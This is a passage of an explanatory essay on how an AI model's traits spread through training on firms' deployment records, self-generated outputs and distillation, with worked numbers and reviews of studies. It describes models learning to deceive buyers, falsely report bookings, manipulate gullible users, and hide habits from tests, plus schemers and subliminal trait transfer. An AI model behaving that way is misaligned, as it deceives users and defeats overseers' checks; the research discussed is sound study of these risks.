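They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with somebody else's suggested answer. The reward depended only on getting the sum right. When the suggestions were right 75% or 90% of the time during training, two runs out of three produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. At 50%, one run in three did. At 10% and 25%, the suggestions had almost no effect by the end. The covariances accounted for the change to within 0.016 on average. Copying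 a correct suggestion earns the reward, so this habit was more of a shortcut than a harmless by-product of training. A salesperson's assurance that a product will work with a customer's system is often right too, since most products work with most systems.

Soubki and colleagues present the equation as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast future ones. They need the model's probabilities from both before and after the update to calculate the covariance. A developer auditing its business data would have an easier job in one respect, because it can work out the firms' data weights before training, but it would still have to guess *k*.

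### Several generations

Firms that upgrade put their scaffolds around the new model, so their agents will again differ from it. In the example, the firms' weighted average is 0.225, which is 0.125 above the current model's 0.10. If this gap stays the same with every release, the long-run result depends on what each new model starts from.

| Release | Each model starts from the last | Each model starts from the same outside data |
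|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.131 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 0.131 |

When each model starts from the last, *a* is the previous model's trait level, and every release adds 0.2 × 0.125, or 0.025, to it. After five releases, the new model shows the trait as often as the firms did at the start. When the developer returns to the same outside data each time, *a* stays at 0.10 and only a fifth of any earlier rise carries over, so the trait levels off near 0.131.

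In general, that ceiling is *a* + 0.125 × *k* / (1 − *k*). It rises from 0.225 at a *k* of 0.5 to 0.60 at a *k* of 0.8, so fresh outside data offer much less protection when deployment data have a lot of influence.

Real developers probably fall between these two cases. Giving an existing model more post-training resembles the steadily rising case. Training from scratch resembles the flat one, except that the web now contains a lot of text written by earlier models. If half of *a* followed the previous model and half stayed fixed at 0.10, the trait would level off at about 0.16.

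The constant gap is the weakest assumption here. A manager's typed instruction might hold the agency's agents at roughly 0.30 whatever the base model's level. If all the firms' habits were fixed this way and each model started from the last, the trait would reach 0.184 after five releases and approach 0.225 without passing it. The gap could also widen. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, uses a simple simulation to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's starting tendencies shape what training amplifies. If the firms' average stayed at 2.25 times the current model's level, as it is at the start, the trait would reach 0.305 after five releases that build on each other. With fixed outside data, it would still settle at about 0.145.

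Data weights will also change. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats the deployed copies of a model as a lineage that follows one policy. The copies all face the same conditions, so having thousands of them does not spread the risk. If they all act in a way that those conditions don't reward, the lineage dies out. Firms that share a model are partly exposed to the same risk. If courts began to award damages for unchecked assurances, the firms whose agents gave the most of them would lose business at the same time. The covariance could then turn negative between one release and the next, if the developer's records covered a long enough period to include the damages.

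### Which traits survive pooling

With a hundred equally weighted firms, a quirk at one firm barely affects the next model. If that firm's agents show a habit at a rate 0.2 higher than other firms' agents, the pooled average rises by 0.002 and, at the same *k* of 0.2, the next model's trait rises by 0.0004. If all hundred firms share the habit, the next model's trait rises by 0.04. Pooling therefore favours habits that work in many businesses, such as telling customers what they hope to hear.

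In December 2025, the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris described the behavioral selection model, a more general way to ask which traits training favours. It focuses on cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence what the AI does. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) argues that this vocabulary could improve alignment research because it may correspond better to how training works.

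Mallen and Shlegeris represent this with a causal graph. The boxes are possible consequences of an AI's actions, arrows run from causes to effects, and one box stands for the pattern having influence in the deployed AI. To judge a pattern, one works out which actions it would produce and follows the arrows from those actions to that box. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second model. A pattern that leads the agent only to write correct code does well, but one that also leads it to pass faulty tests and get a high score from the second model does better.

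Very different patterns can do equally well. Redwood Research's later essay *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families. The first seeks reward, or influence over the AI's behaviour, for its own sake. The second, called schemers, seeks influence to serve some further goal. The third, called "kludges", consists of patchworks of narrower drives that together earn as much reward. All three could behave alike in training and then differently after release. Which one emerges also depends on factors other than reward, such as how simple a pattern is and what the model tended to do before this stage of training.

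A graph for the sales agency would start at the unchecked assurance, with an arrow to the buyer's signature. Two paths lead from the signature to the next model. One runs through the developer's decision to keep the conversation, and the other through the agency's growth, which produces more data. Another arrow leads to the buyer's cancellation, which may come too late to affect training.

Several patterns could produce the same sales transcript. The agent may have learned how salespeople talk, or it may tend to please whoever it is talking to. The two patterns might never lead to different behavior on sales calls. But when a hospital asks the next model to compare two scanners, a pattern for sales talk may not affect the answer, while a pattern for pleasing people would. The developer cannot tell which of the two it is strengthening by counting assurances in the agency's records.

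Mallen later wrote that the model leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which might be the main source of its motivations. It also omits many of the concrete ways in which motivations form. Mallen expects AI culture to matter more as AIs gain better memory and more ways to communicate. Firms already have a simple version of AI culture in agents' shared memory files. A habit can spread through these files without training, so a graph that runs only through training would not include it.

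### Why varied training favours general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) puts part of this argument in mathematical form. Its Trait Selection Decomposition, tested on several models and training set-ups, measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments (types of task together with their scoring), such as seeking reward.

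Suppose a developer can run a thousand rounds of training. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced a thousand times. If the developer spreads them evenly over a hundred environments, each local trick can be reinforced only ten times, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be reinforced a thousand times. The general strategy can then become more common than the local tricks, even if it started out rarer or worked slightly less well in each environment.

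*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a toy version of the idea, found that the less likely a model was to reason about reward at the start, the more varied its training had to be for such reasoning to dominate. The boundary was close to a straight line when both quantities were on logarithmic scales. A commenter on the post noted that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. That seems an important qualification for business data, because checking a product's specifications before answering is useful in every industry, just as soothing the customer is. Variety helps both, so which one training favours depends on how the developer measures success. Soothing has the advantage if the developer keeps conversations that ended in a signature, but checking does better if the developer waits to see whether the product worked.

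Current training is varied. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that large training runs for AI agents use about a million environments and that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining. But Lambert also describes a newer recipe in which developers train a specialist model for each field, then train one final model to match all of them. A sales specialist would train only on sales, so sales tricks would face less competition from general strategies before they reached the final model. It is an open question whether the final model would use those tricks only in sales calls.

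Selection can also act only on habits that some firm's agents already show, because in the formula a habit that none of them show has no covariance with anything. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that a reward can likewise act only on behaviour that a model tries out. Thousands of firms writing their own scaffolds will try far more approaches than one developer would think of, including better ways to help customers and some unpleasant ways to retain them.

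### Luck, combinations and corrections

The formula gives 0.125 whether the agency's assurances won its contracts or it held the only licence to resell a popular product. But luck alone wouldn't shift the model in a consistent direction. If the four data weights were assigned to the four firms at random, the next model would average 0.11 over many draws, the same as with equal weights, though a single draw could produce anything from 0.099 to 0.125. Among thousands of firms of similar size, the effects of luck would mostly cancel out, but not if one firm supplied most of the data. Where each model starts from the last, accidental shifts can also accumulate over several releases, a process biologists call drift.

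Averaging one trait at a time misses how traits combine. Suppose the agency promises compatibility freely but refunds every customer it disappoints, while the web shop promises little and never gives refunds. A model trained on both firms' records might learn to promise freely and refuse refunds, which neither firm did. The predicted average for each trait could be exactly right, and the model would still behave worse than either firm. A developer could measure the combination as a separate trait, but would first have to think of it.

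Developers also correct traits they notice. In the earlier case, where each model starts from the last and the trait grows by 0.025 per release, suppose the developer tests every model before release and trains away half of any excess over 0.10. The trait then never rises above 0.125. Even a crude correction stops the climb, as long as the developer repeats it and the test detects the trait.

The test is hard to get right. Redwood Research warns that training against the misaligned motives that are easiest to notice can leave behind ones that are harder to notice, and something similar could happen with a sales habit. If the test counts only spoken assurances, an agent that never mentions the clinic's old database will pass. The habit of leaving out such problems can then keep growing by 0.025 a release while the measured habit stays flat. To catch this, the developer would need a check that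 it never trains on, such as calling a sample of buyers six weeks later to ask whether the product works.

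## Experiments that train models on selected or successful outputs

The worked model was based on the assumption that training an AI model on firms' records moves it towards the habits in those records. Researchers can test this on a small scale by having a model do tasks, keeping some of its outputs, training the next version on those and repeating the process. The result depends mostly on how they choose which outputs to keep.

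### Keeping the plans that work

Corrêa and colleagues ran one of the cleanest tests, because a program could check every answer. They trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on three kinds of planning puzzle. In Blocksworld, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks into a target pattern. In Rovers, it directs robots on Mars that collect samples, take pictures and send back results. In Sokoban, it moves boxes around a warehouse by pushing but never pulling them, so a box in a corner may be stuck for good. The team generated 1,000 tasks of varying difficulty for each puzzle and trained a separate line of models for each puzzle.

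In every round, the current model attempts all 1,000 tasks, writing out its reasoning and then a plan. The checking program removes the plans that fail. The team adds the working plans to those from earlier rounds and keeps only the shortest for each task. It then fine-tunes the original Qwen3 4B on this collection to make the next generation. Because training restarts from the original model each time, earlier generations affect later ones only through their saved outputs.

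The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 1,000, averaged over three runs, and the number that all three runs solved.

| Puzzle | Original model | Fifth generation | Increase | Solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52 | 154 | 196% | 5, rising to 38 |
| Rovers | 41 | 206 | 401% | 1, rising to 105 |
| Sokoban | 33 | 97 | 196% | 9, rising to 60 |

Most of the improvement came in the first three generations. The later models also solved harder tasks. In Blocksworld, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35.

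Selection made much of the difference. When the team kept every Blocksworld attempt, right or wrong, the fifth generation solved only 79 tasks, although it had trained on 4,017 examples instead of the 356 used with selection. Corrêa and colleagues think the unselected examples mainly taught the model to follow the format and instructions.

The models were trained and tested on the same tasks, so some of the gain could be recall. Recall is probably not the main explanation, because the 356 examples included at most one per task, so the fifth generation had trained on working plans for about 356 Blocksworld tasks and still solved only 154. But the main experiment provides little evidence of how well the models would do on tasks that no earlier generation had solved.

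Despite the preference for short plans, Corrêa and colleagues saw no clear trend in plan length across generations. When two generations solved the same task, their plans were often equally long. A developer's secondary selection criteria may therefore have little effect on later models, at least when few tasks have several good answers to choose from.

### Why keeping successes acts as a reward

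Corrêa and colleagues also prove that this procedure is a special case of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. The proof is short. Let *x* be a task, *y* an attempt at it, and π(*y*|*x*) the probability that the model writes that attempt. The reward *R* is 1 if the attempt works and 0 if it fails. REINFORCE takes *N* attempts and changes the weights in the direction

(1/*N*) × sum of *R* × ∇log π(*y*|*x*)

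where ∇log π(*y*|*x*) is the direction that most quickly makes the attempt more likely. Failed attempts have a reward of 0, so they drop out of the sum. If *N*₊ attempts succeeded, what remains is

(*N*₊/*N*) × average of ∇log π(*y*|*x*) over the successes

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, changes the weights in the direction of that same average. The two methods differ only in step length. With 52 successes in 1,000 attempts, the REINFORCE step is 0.052 times as long as the fine-tuning step, and a larger learning rate would make up the difference.

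The second part of the proof covers successes saved from earlier models. If they make up a share λ of the data, each success counts as if its reward were proportional to

(1 − λ) + λ × π_old(*y*|*x*) / π(*y*|*x*)

Suppose half the data are old, and the old model was ten times as likely as the current one to write a particular answer. That answer then counts 5.5 times as much as one that both models were equally likely to write. Old records therefore pull a model back towards successful habits it has since lost. If a developer had trained its model to stop giving the sales agency's unchecked assurances, training on last year's closed deals could bring them back.

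The proof compares the directions of single updates. Fine-tuning takes many steps on the same records, and the model moves further from the one that generated them, so a developer can't use the proof to predict the result of training.

In the puzzles, anyone can read the program that sets the reward. When the records come from real use, *R* is 1 if a user posts the answer, pastes the code into a project or signs the contract. Corrêa and colleagues call this reward function opaque because it consists of many people's choices, and the developer can't easily inspect or edit it. Besides the possible clash with safety training, they worry that a bias in what people keep could build up over generations. Their experiment doesn't test either possibility, because the checking program never accepted a bad plan.

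The formula also counts a lost sale as zero, not as a penalty, so the candid answer that lost the sale becomes rarer only because other answers become more common. Some training methods directly reduce the probability of rejected answers, which can change the outcome over many generations.

### Repetition with little or no selection

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's traits grow stronger when it trains on its own outputs. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. They gave models from the Qwen and Llama families seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, flattery, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and a "misaligned" tendency to give reckless advice.

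In the basic version, Roe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples of one trait and asked it open-ended questions about everyday dilemmas. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers and repeated the process. A second model scored the trait from 1 to 100. They counted the trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first fine-tuned model.

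Planted traits seldom grew stronger. A trait could persist for 20 cycles without growing if each cycle had enough examples. With few examples, it usually faded but occasionally surged. For instance, superstitious optimism surged in some runs that began with 24 examples, but with 26 it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. When the team reran settings that had produced surges, using the same model with the planted trait but new random draws, 43 of 170 runs surged again. When they also retrained that model, only one of 170 did. This last result may make amplification look more fragile than it is, because for some traits the retrained model often did not acquire the trait at all.

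Roe and colleagues also had models write free-standing documents, which are closer to the web pages that developers collect. The trait was amplified in 12 of 270 trials, or about 4%.

Amplifying a trait often ruined the model. One superstitious, optimistic model ended up writing little except strings of lucky emojis, which would be of little commercial use. The damage was less visible in models that became much more flattering. They fell into stock phrases of praise but stayed fluent, even while congratulating people on stopping their medication or maxing out their credit cards. This result is more worrying for a business because customers might not notice anything wrong.

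Repeated training on a model's own outputs can also cause model collapse, in which rarer kinds of output disappear and quality declines. Fresh human data can prevent this. Corrêa and colleagues saw no clear sign of collapse over ten generations of training on selected plans, but selection may only delay it.

Preference training gave a different result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. Roe and colleagues took the chosen answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. When each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, training amplified traits under a wide range of settings. Bliss grew a lot, contempt for humanity moderately and misalignment only slightly. When each cycle restarted from the original weights,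 amplification occurred in only one configuration, and the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

Repeatedly training one model on its own documents, without the pairs, produced no amplification, so carrying over the weights was not enough by itself. Each pair trains the model away from the older model and towards the newer one, and each cycle that keeps the weights moves it further in that direction. The two versions of preference training resemble the two cases in the worked model, where each release starts either from the previous release or from the same outside data.

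### How the two results fit together

Corrêa and colleagues restarted from the original model every round and still got steady improvement. Roe and colleagues also restarted from the original model, but the traits in their experiment mostly stayed level or faded. The two experiments differed mainly in which outputs reached the next round.

In the imitation experiments of Roe and colleagues, an answer full of bliss had no more weight in training than a plain one. In the worked model's terms, the covariance between the trait and data weight was roughly zero, so changes in the trait came mostly from imperfect copying. In the puzzle experiment, failed plans had no weight, so whatever made plans work became more common. The Blocksworld models that trained on every attempt fall between these two cases. They improved for two generations and then levelled off at about 80 solved tasks, much as the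 planted traits levelled off.

This suggests that a habit will become more common over generations if it appears more often in the records a developer keeps than in those it discards, and will otherwise persist or fade. The sales agency's assurances could become more common if the developer keeps only records of closed deals. Its agents' use of semicolons probably would not, unless semicolons happened to appear more often in closed deals.

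Models may not pick up habits such as reassuring buyers as quickly as they improved at puzzles. A model that learns to solve a two-box Sokoban puzzle can use that skill on three boxes, so each success makes new ones possible. Reassuring a buyer doesn't make harder kinds of reassurance possible in the same way.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves mathematically that retraining a model on the outputs people pick moves it towards what they prefer. In experiments in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an image model retrained on picked images produced more and more aeroplanes, the most preferred class. When an attacker influenced the picking, adding a limited amount of real data did not defend against the attack. A firm might use a similar attack to distort a rival's next model.

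Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' tastes change as well. In each round, users choose among several outputs, the next model trains on their choices, and their tastes move towards what the new model produces. If the model trains only on their choices, an output with a large enough early lead eventually crowds out all the others, so the result depends on the starting point. If a large enough share of the training data comes from a fixed outside source, the system reaches the same end state wherever it starts.

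Suppose a model initially writes soothing answers 10% of the time. Suppose also that buyers shown one soothing and one candid answer pick the soothing one 60% of the time, and that their tastes don't change. If each new model trains only on the picked answers, the soothing share rises to about 12% after one round, 43% after ten and 85% after twenty. If 80% of the training data instead comes from a fixed source with 10% soothing answers, the share never rises above about 10.5%. With only 20% from that source, it levels off at 25%.

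### Selling to simulated customers

A customer can reward a false claim, unlike a puzzle checker, which rewards only plans that work. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on simulated success in sales, elections and social media. They use "Moloch", a name borrowed from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, to mean competition that leaves everyone worse off.

For sales, El and Zou gave a model the descriptions of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. The model wrote two pitches for each product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played the customers, using a different biography for each. In one method, the model trained only on the pitches that most customers preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou then tested the trained model on 1,024 new products and used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to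 look for pitches that misrepresented the product.

| Model | Training data | Wins against its untrained version | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen3 8B | Winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

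In one false pitch, the trained model praised a watch case's soft silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. The agency's unchecked assurance about the clinic's database is the same kind of claim. El and Zou say this behaviour appeared even though they had told the models to stay truthful, so a firm's scaffold that tells the model to be honest may not fully prevent it.

The paper's abstract pairs its best-known figures, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but they come from different training methods. The Llama model that gained 6.3 percentage points in its win rate misrepresented products 5.7% more often, while the one with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points. That 14.0% amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024, less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model.

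The table also doesn't show that lying helped the models sell. Misrepresentation rose most, by 57%, in a Qwen model that sold hardly any better than before. Perhaps winning pitches tended to be more specific, and the model learned to supply details even when it had to make them up.

Other results are stronger. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.4% to 3.6% when it trained on comments as well as winning pitches, and it won 57% of its contests against the untrained version. In the social media task, which asked for posts about news stories, Qwen won 57.5% of its contests after the same kind of training, and the share of its posts with invented facts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In the election task, both models used more populist rhetoric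 with both audiences. Their disinformation rose by about a quarter with the audience described by biographies but, on average, did not rise with the other audience.

Together, the experiments suggest that training a model on what an audience prefers can make it less honest, but whether and how much this happens depends on the model, the task and the audience.

Simulated customers are a fair guide to what people find appealing. When El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions, the people preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, almost exactly its win rate in the simulation. But neither the people nor the simulated customers received the product, so nobody could return a watch case after finding that it wasn't silicone. El and Zou accept that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which might reduce the problem.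 They also point out that AI agents may soon do much of people's shopping, in which case simulated customers would be realistic.

Developers have some control over this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune an OpenAI model on election data, the company's fine-tuning service rejected the data. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell.

### Thumbs up from users who cannot check

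The idea that user feedback might teach a model to deceive is older than these sales experiments. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one test, the model was a booking assistant whose booking tool always returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned it. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was falsely telling them that their tickets were booked.

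In another test, the assistant talked to simulated users about personal problems such as drug use. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a few gullible ones rewarded it for encouraging them to go ahead. Even when only 2% were gullible, the assistant learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

That result shows a weakness in the worked model's use of averages, under which a quirk at one firm in a hundred barely changed the next model. If the training records show when the quirk helps, the next model can learn to use it fully in those situations and not in others. For example, a habit that works only on anxious first-time buyers could persist even if the firm's records are pooled with those of thousands of firms that never meet such buyers.

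Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This worked better in some tests, but the booking assistant stopped lying about tickets and began to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A developer that deletes false statements from its sales records could similarly end up with a model that changes the subject instead of lying.

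The harmful behaviour often carried over to tasks outside the training set, which is relevant to whether a model used in a hospital could show a habit learned from a sales agency. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Their written reasoning revealed more than these tests did. In it, the models nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, but often showed that they were willing to manipulate or deceive people for their supposed benefit.

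Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and picked situations in which they expected trouble. Companies have since trained models on the reactions of real people. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it flattered users, and Meta has described a longer programme in more detail.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of a model behind user-created chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested on the public increased engagement. The best raised its breadth by 8.8% and its depth by 19.4%. Paid annotators supplied the main reward because users' behaviour was too noisy. But Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs up, and used those predictions to select training examples.

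These characters are like small firms in that each has its own instructions and following, and they all share a model that learns from their conversations. Meta limits any one character to 3% of the selected conversations, however popular it is. The cap weakens the link between a character's success and its share of the training data, but some of a character's conversations can still be selected over others.

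### Selection among whole models

The experiments so far select outputs. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) instead simulates a population of competing whole models, without using actual language models. Each simulated model has a set of beliefs, and each belief has two scores, one for how good it looks on an alignment test and one for how much good it does. Models that do well on the test leave more copies.

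Eicher drew a tenth of the beliefs from a deceptive group, which mostly looked good and did harm. By the end, 32% of the population's beliefs were deceptive. Some of the increase comes from the definitions, because the neutral group was centred near zero and must have contained some beliefs that looked slightly good and did slight harm. Improving the test over time lowered the final deceptive share by about four percentage points compared with the baseline. Combining that with changing questions and random mutation lowered it by about nine points, without reducing test scores.

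This design is relevant to cases where customers switch between developers, or where a developer discards versions with poor scores. It is less relevant to pooled business data, because each simulated model inherits from a single parent.

### What an experiment with firms would need

The language models in these experiments had between one billion and 70 billion parameters, and most were near the low end. Their training sets ranged from a few dozen examples to several thousand. In many of the experiments, all of the fine-tuning data consisted of selected or self-generated outputs, whereas a developer would mix business records with much other data. The size of an effect in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to its size in a commercial model. Larger models might be less likely to learn a bad habit, or they might be better at identifying which customers reward it.

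Most of the experiments also trained a model for one task at a time. A commercial model learns sales, medicine and programming together, and habits from one field can reinforce or cancel those from another.

None of these experiments included firms. In El and Zou's experiment, two pitches from the same model competed for a customer, but winning brought no market share or staff, and the winner supplied no extra data in the next round. The theoretical work also mostly leaves out competitors. Of the four earlier studies that Wei and colleagues compare with their own, only one includes more than one model, and it found that otherwise harmless selection can backfire when models influence each other.

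All of the language-model experiments started from an already trained model. A developer building a new base model would mix business records into trillions of words of other text and then apply its own post-training, which could remove a habit or bring it back. Roe and colleagues' document experiment comes closest to testing this, but they describe it as many orders of magnitude smaller than real pretraining.

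A more direct test could give twenty simulated firms the same model but different scaffolds, let them compete for customers, and weight each firm's data by its revenue. The researchers would then train a new model from scratch on the firms' weighted records and some outside text. For comparison, they would train several more models from scratch on the same records and text, each with the weights shuffled at random among the firms, since a single shuffle could favour a particular habit by luck. If the first model consistently made more unchecked assurances than the others at a firm that had supplied no records, the firms' success would be the likely cause.

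## Experiments on passing traits through synthetic data and distillation

A simpler experiment uses only two models. A teacher model produces data, and a student model trains on it. The researchers then check whether the student has picked up anything they didn't intend the data to teach. This leaves out firms, customers and competition, but it isolates the step in which one model's habits pass to another through data.

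### What distillation copies

To distil a model (the teacher), a developer sends it a set of prompts, throws out answers that are wrong or badly formatted, and trains another model (the student) to predict the rest word by word. The student has no access to the teacher's weights.

A developer that runs the teacher model can pass on more than the teacher's text. For example, where the teacher wrote "straightforward", it may have given that word a probability of 60%, "possible" 30% and "difficult" 10%. The student can train to match all three probabilities (soft labels) instead of only the word the teacher picked (a hard label). In one version of this method, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next word.

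Training on a firm's customer records resembles distillation, because a model wrote the answers in both cases. But customers chose the questions in those records, which may also show whether a booking or cancellation followed, so a developer can keep the exchanges that went well. Someone distilling a model chooses the questions themselves and usually doesn't learn what the answers led to. Success therefore matters mainly when they decide which model to copy. The student model then learns its teacher's useless habits along with the ones that made it worth copying.

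If the teacher is a firm's finished product, the student also learns behavior that comes from the product's scaffold, even though the scaffold isn't in the training data. A rival that distils the sales agency's chatbot could get a model that plays down drawbacks without a prompt telling it to.

### Owls in number sequences

Anyone who reads enough of the agency's replies could notice that habit. In July 2025, the AI researcher Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that traits can also pass through data that seem unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

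Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that researchers told a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to favour a particular animal or tree, such as owls, and had it produce only numbers. They then trained a student model on those numbers. When prompted, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code.

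In another version, the teacher was a misaligned model that gave answers that seemed malicious. The team removed numbers with known bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the students still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects the filter may have missed some meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which trait they came from.

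A preference for a particular animal is much simpler than a way of doing business, a limitation that Cloud and colleagues acknowledge. The result with misaligned teachers is more relevant to firms because it involved a broad tendency.

### Why matching numbers can change a preference

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about one small step of training. A simplified version assumes that teacher and student start with identical weights and that training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

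*η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

where *η* sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's move and the teacher's is

Δ · (*η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η* ‖*J*Δ‖²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher's move increased its preference for owls, the student's step will, to a first approximation, either increase the student's preference for owls or leave it unchanged.

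Suppose a teacher and a student both start as the same model, with only two weights, *u* and *v*, both set to 0. The model's output on number prompts is *u* + *v*, and its preference for owls is *u*. Training raises the teacher's *u* to 1, so its number output becomes 1. Training the student to match that output raises its *u* and *v* equally, until each is 0.5. The student then matches the teacher's number output exactly and has half the teacher's preference for owls. If the student's preference for owls were *u* − *v* instead, the same training would leave that preference at 0.

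The theorem covers only the first training step, and real distillation takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studies training over many steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. A student with the same starting weights was trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

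The directions that improved the student's match to the spare outputs and its digit recognition were almost unrelated, but they agreed slightly on 78% of the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part from each step, digit recognition fell to the level of guessing, but the student still matched the spare outputs just as well. The trait had come from these small overlaps adding up over many steps.

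*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that as a teacher moves away from the starting point it shares with the student, its signal first becomes clearer, but the student may then recover a smaller fraction of the change. A firm that has fine-tuned its model heavily could therefore pass on less of the model's character this way than one that has fine-tuned lightly.

In language models, the nudges seem to add up to a fairly simple change, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, compared a model's activity with and without an instruction such as "You love cats" and averaged the difference into such a pattern, called a steering vector. A teacher given the vector instead of the instruction produced numbers that passed on the preference, and removing the vector from an instructed teacher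 stopped the transfer. The student had learned a closely matching vector, and undoing the change along that vector removed over half of its new preference.

This suggests that a firm's instructions are more likely to pass on in this hidden way if they work as a single vector. Of the 16 animals that Blank and colleagues tested in a Qwen model, four had vectors that did not shift the model's preferences at all, and students did not acquire those four preferences. An instruction like "Be upbeat" may well work as a single vector, but "Mention the integration work only after the demonstration" probably doesn't.

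### Variants of one model, and a new model

If hidden transfer requires models to start from the same weights, it should be strong between firms that fine-tune copies of the same model. If a logistics firm trained its copy on delivery forecasts from the sales agency's model, that copy could pick up some of the agency model's salesmanship, even though the forecasts are only numbers. A base model trained from scratch starts from different random weights, so it should learn salesmanship mainly from text that displays it.

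However, developers often build several versions on one pretrained model, and those versions may remain similar enough for traits to pass between them. Blank and colleagues tested two models from the OLMo 3 family, one trained to follow instructions and one to reason at length. A steering vector from either model helped predict the other's number sequences. Vectors helped less reliably between OLMo and Qwen models, and OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

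*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), the most thorough test of the condition, found exceptions to it. The researchers used small Pythia and OLMo models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and compared the students with controls trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control and, in those cases, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal.

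| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

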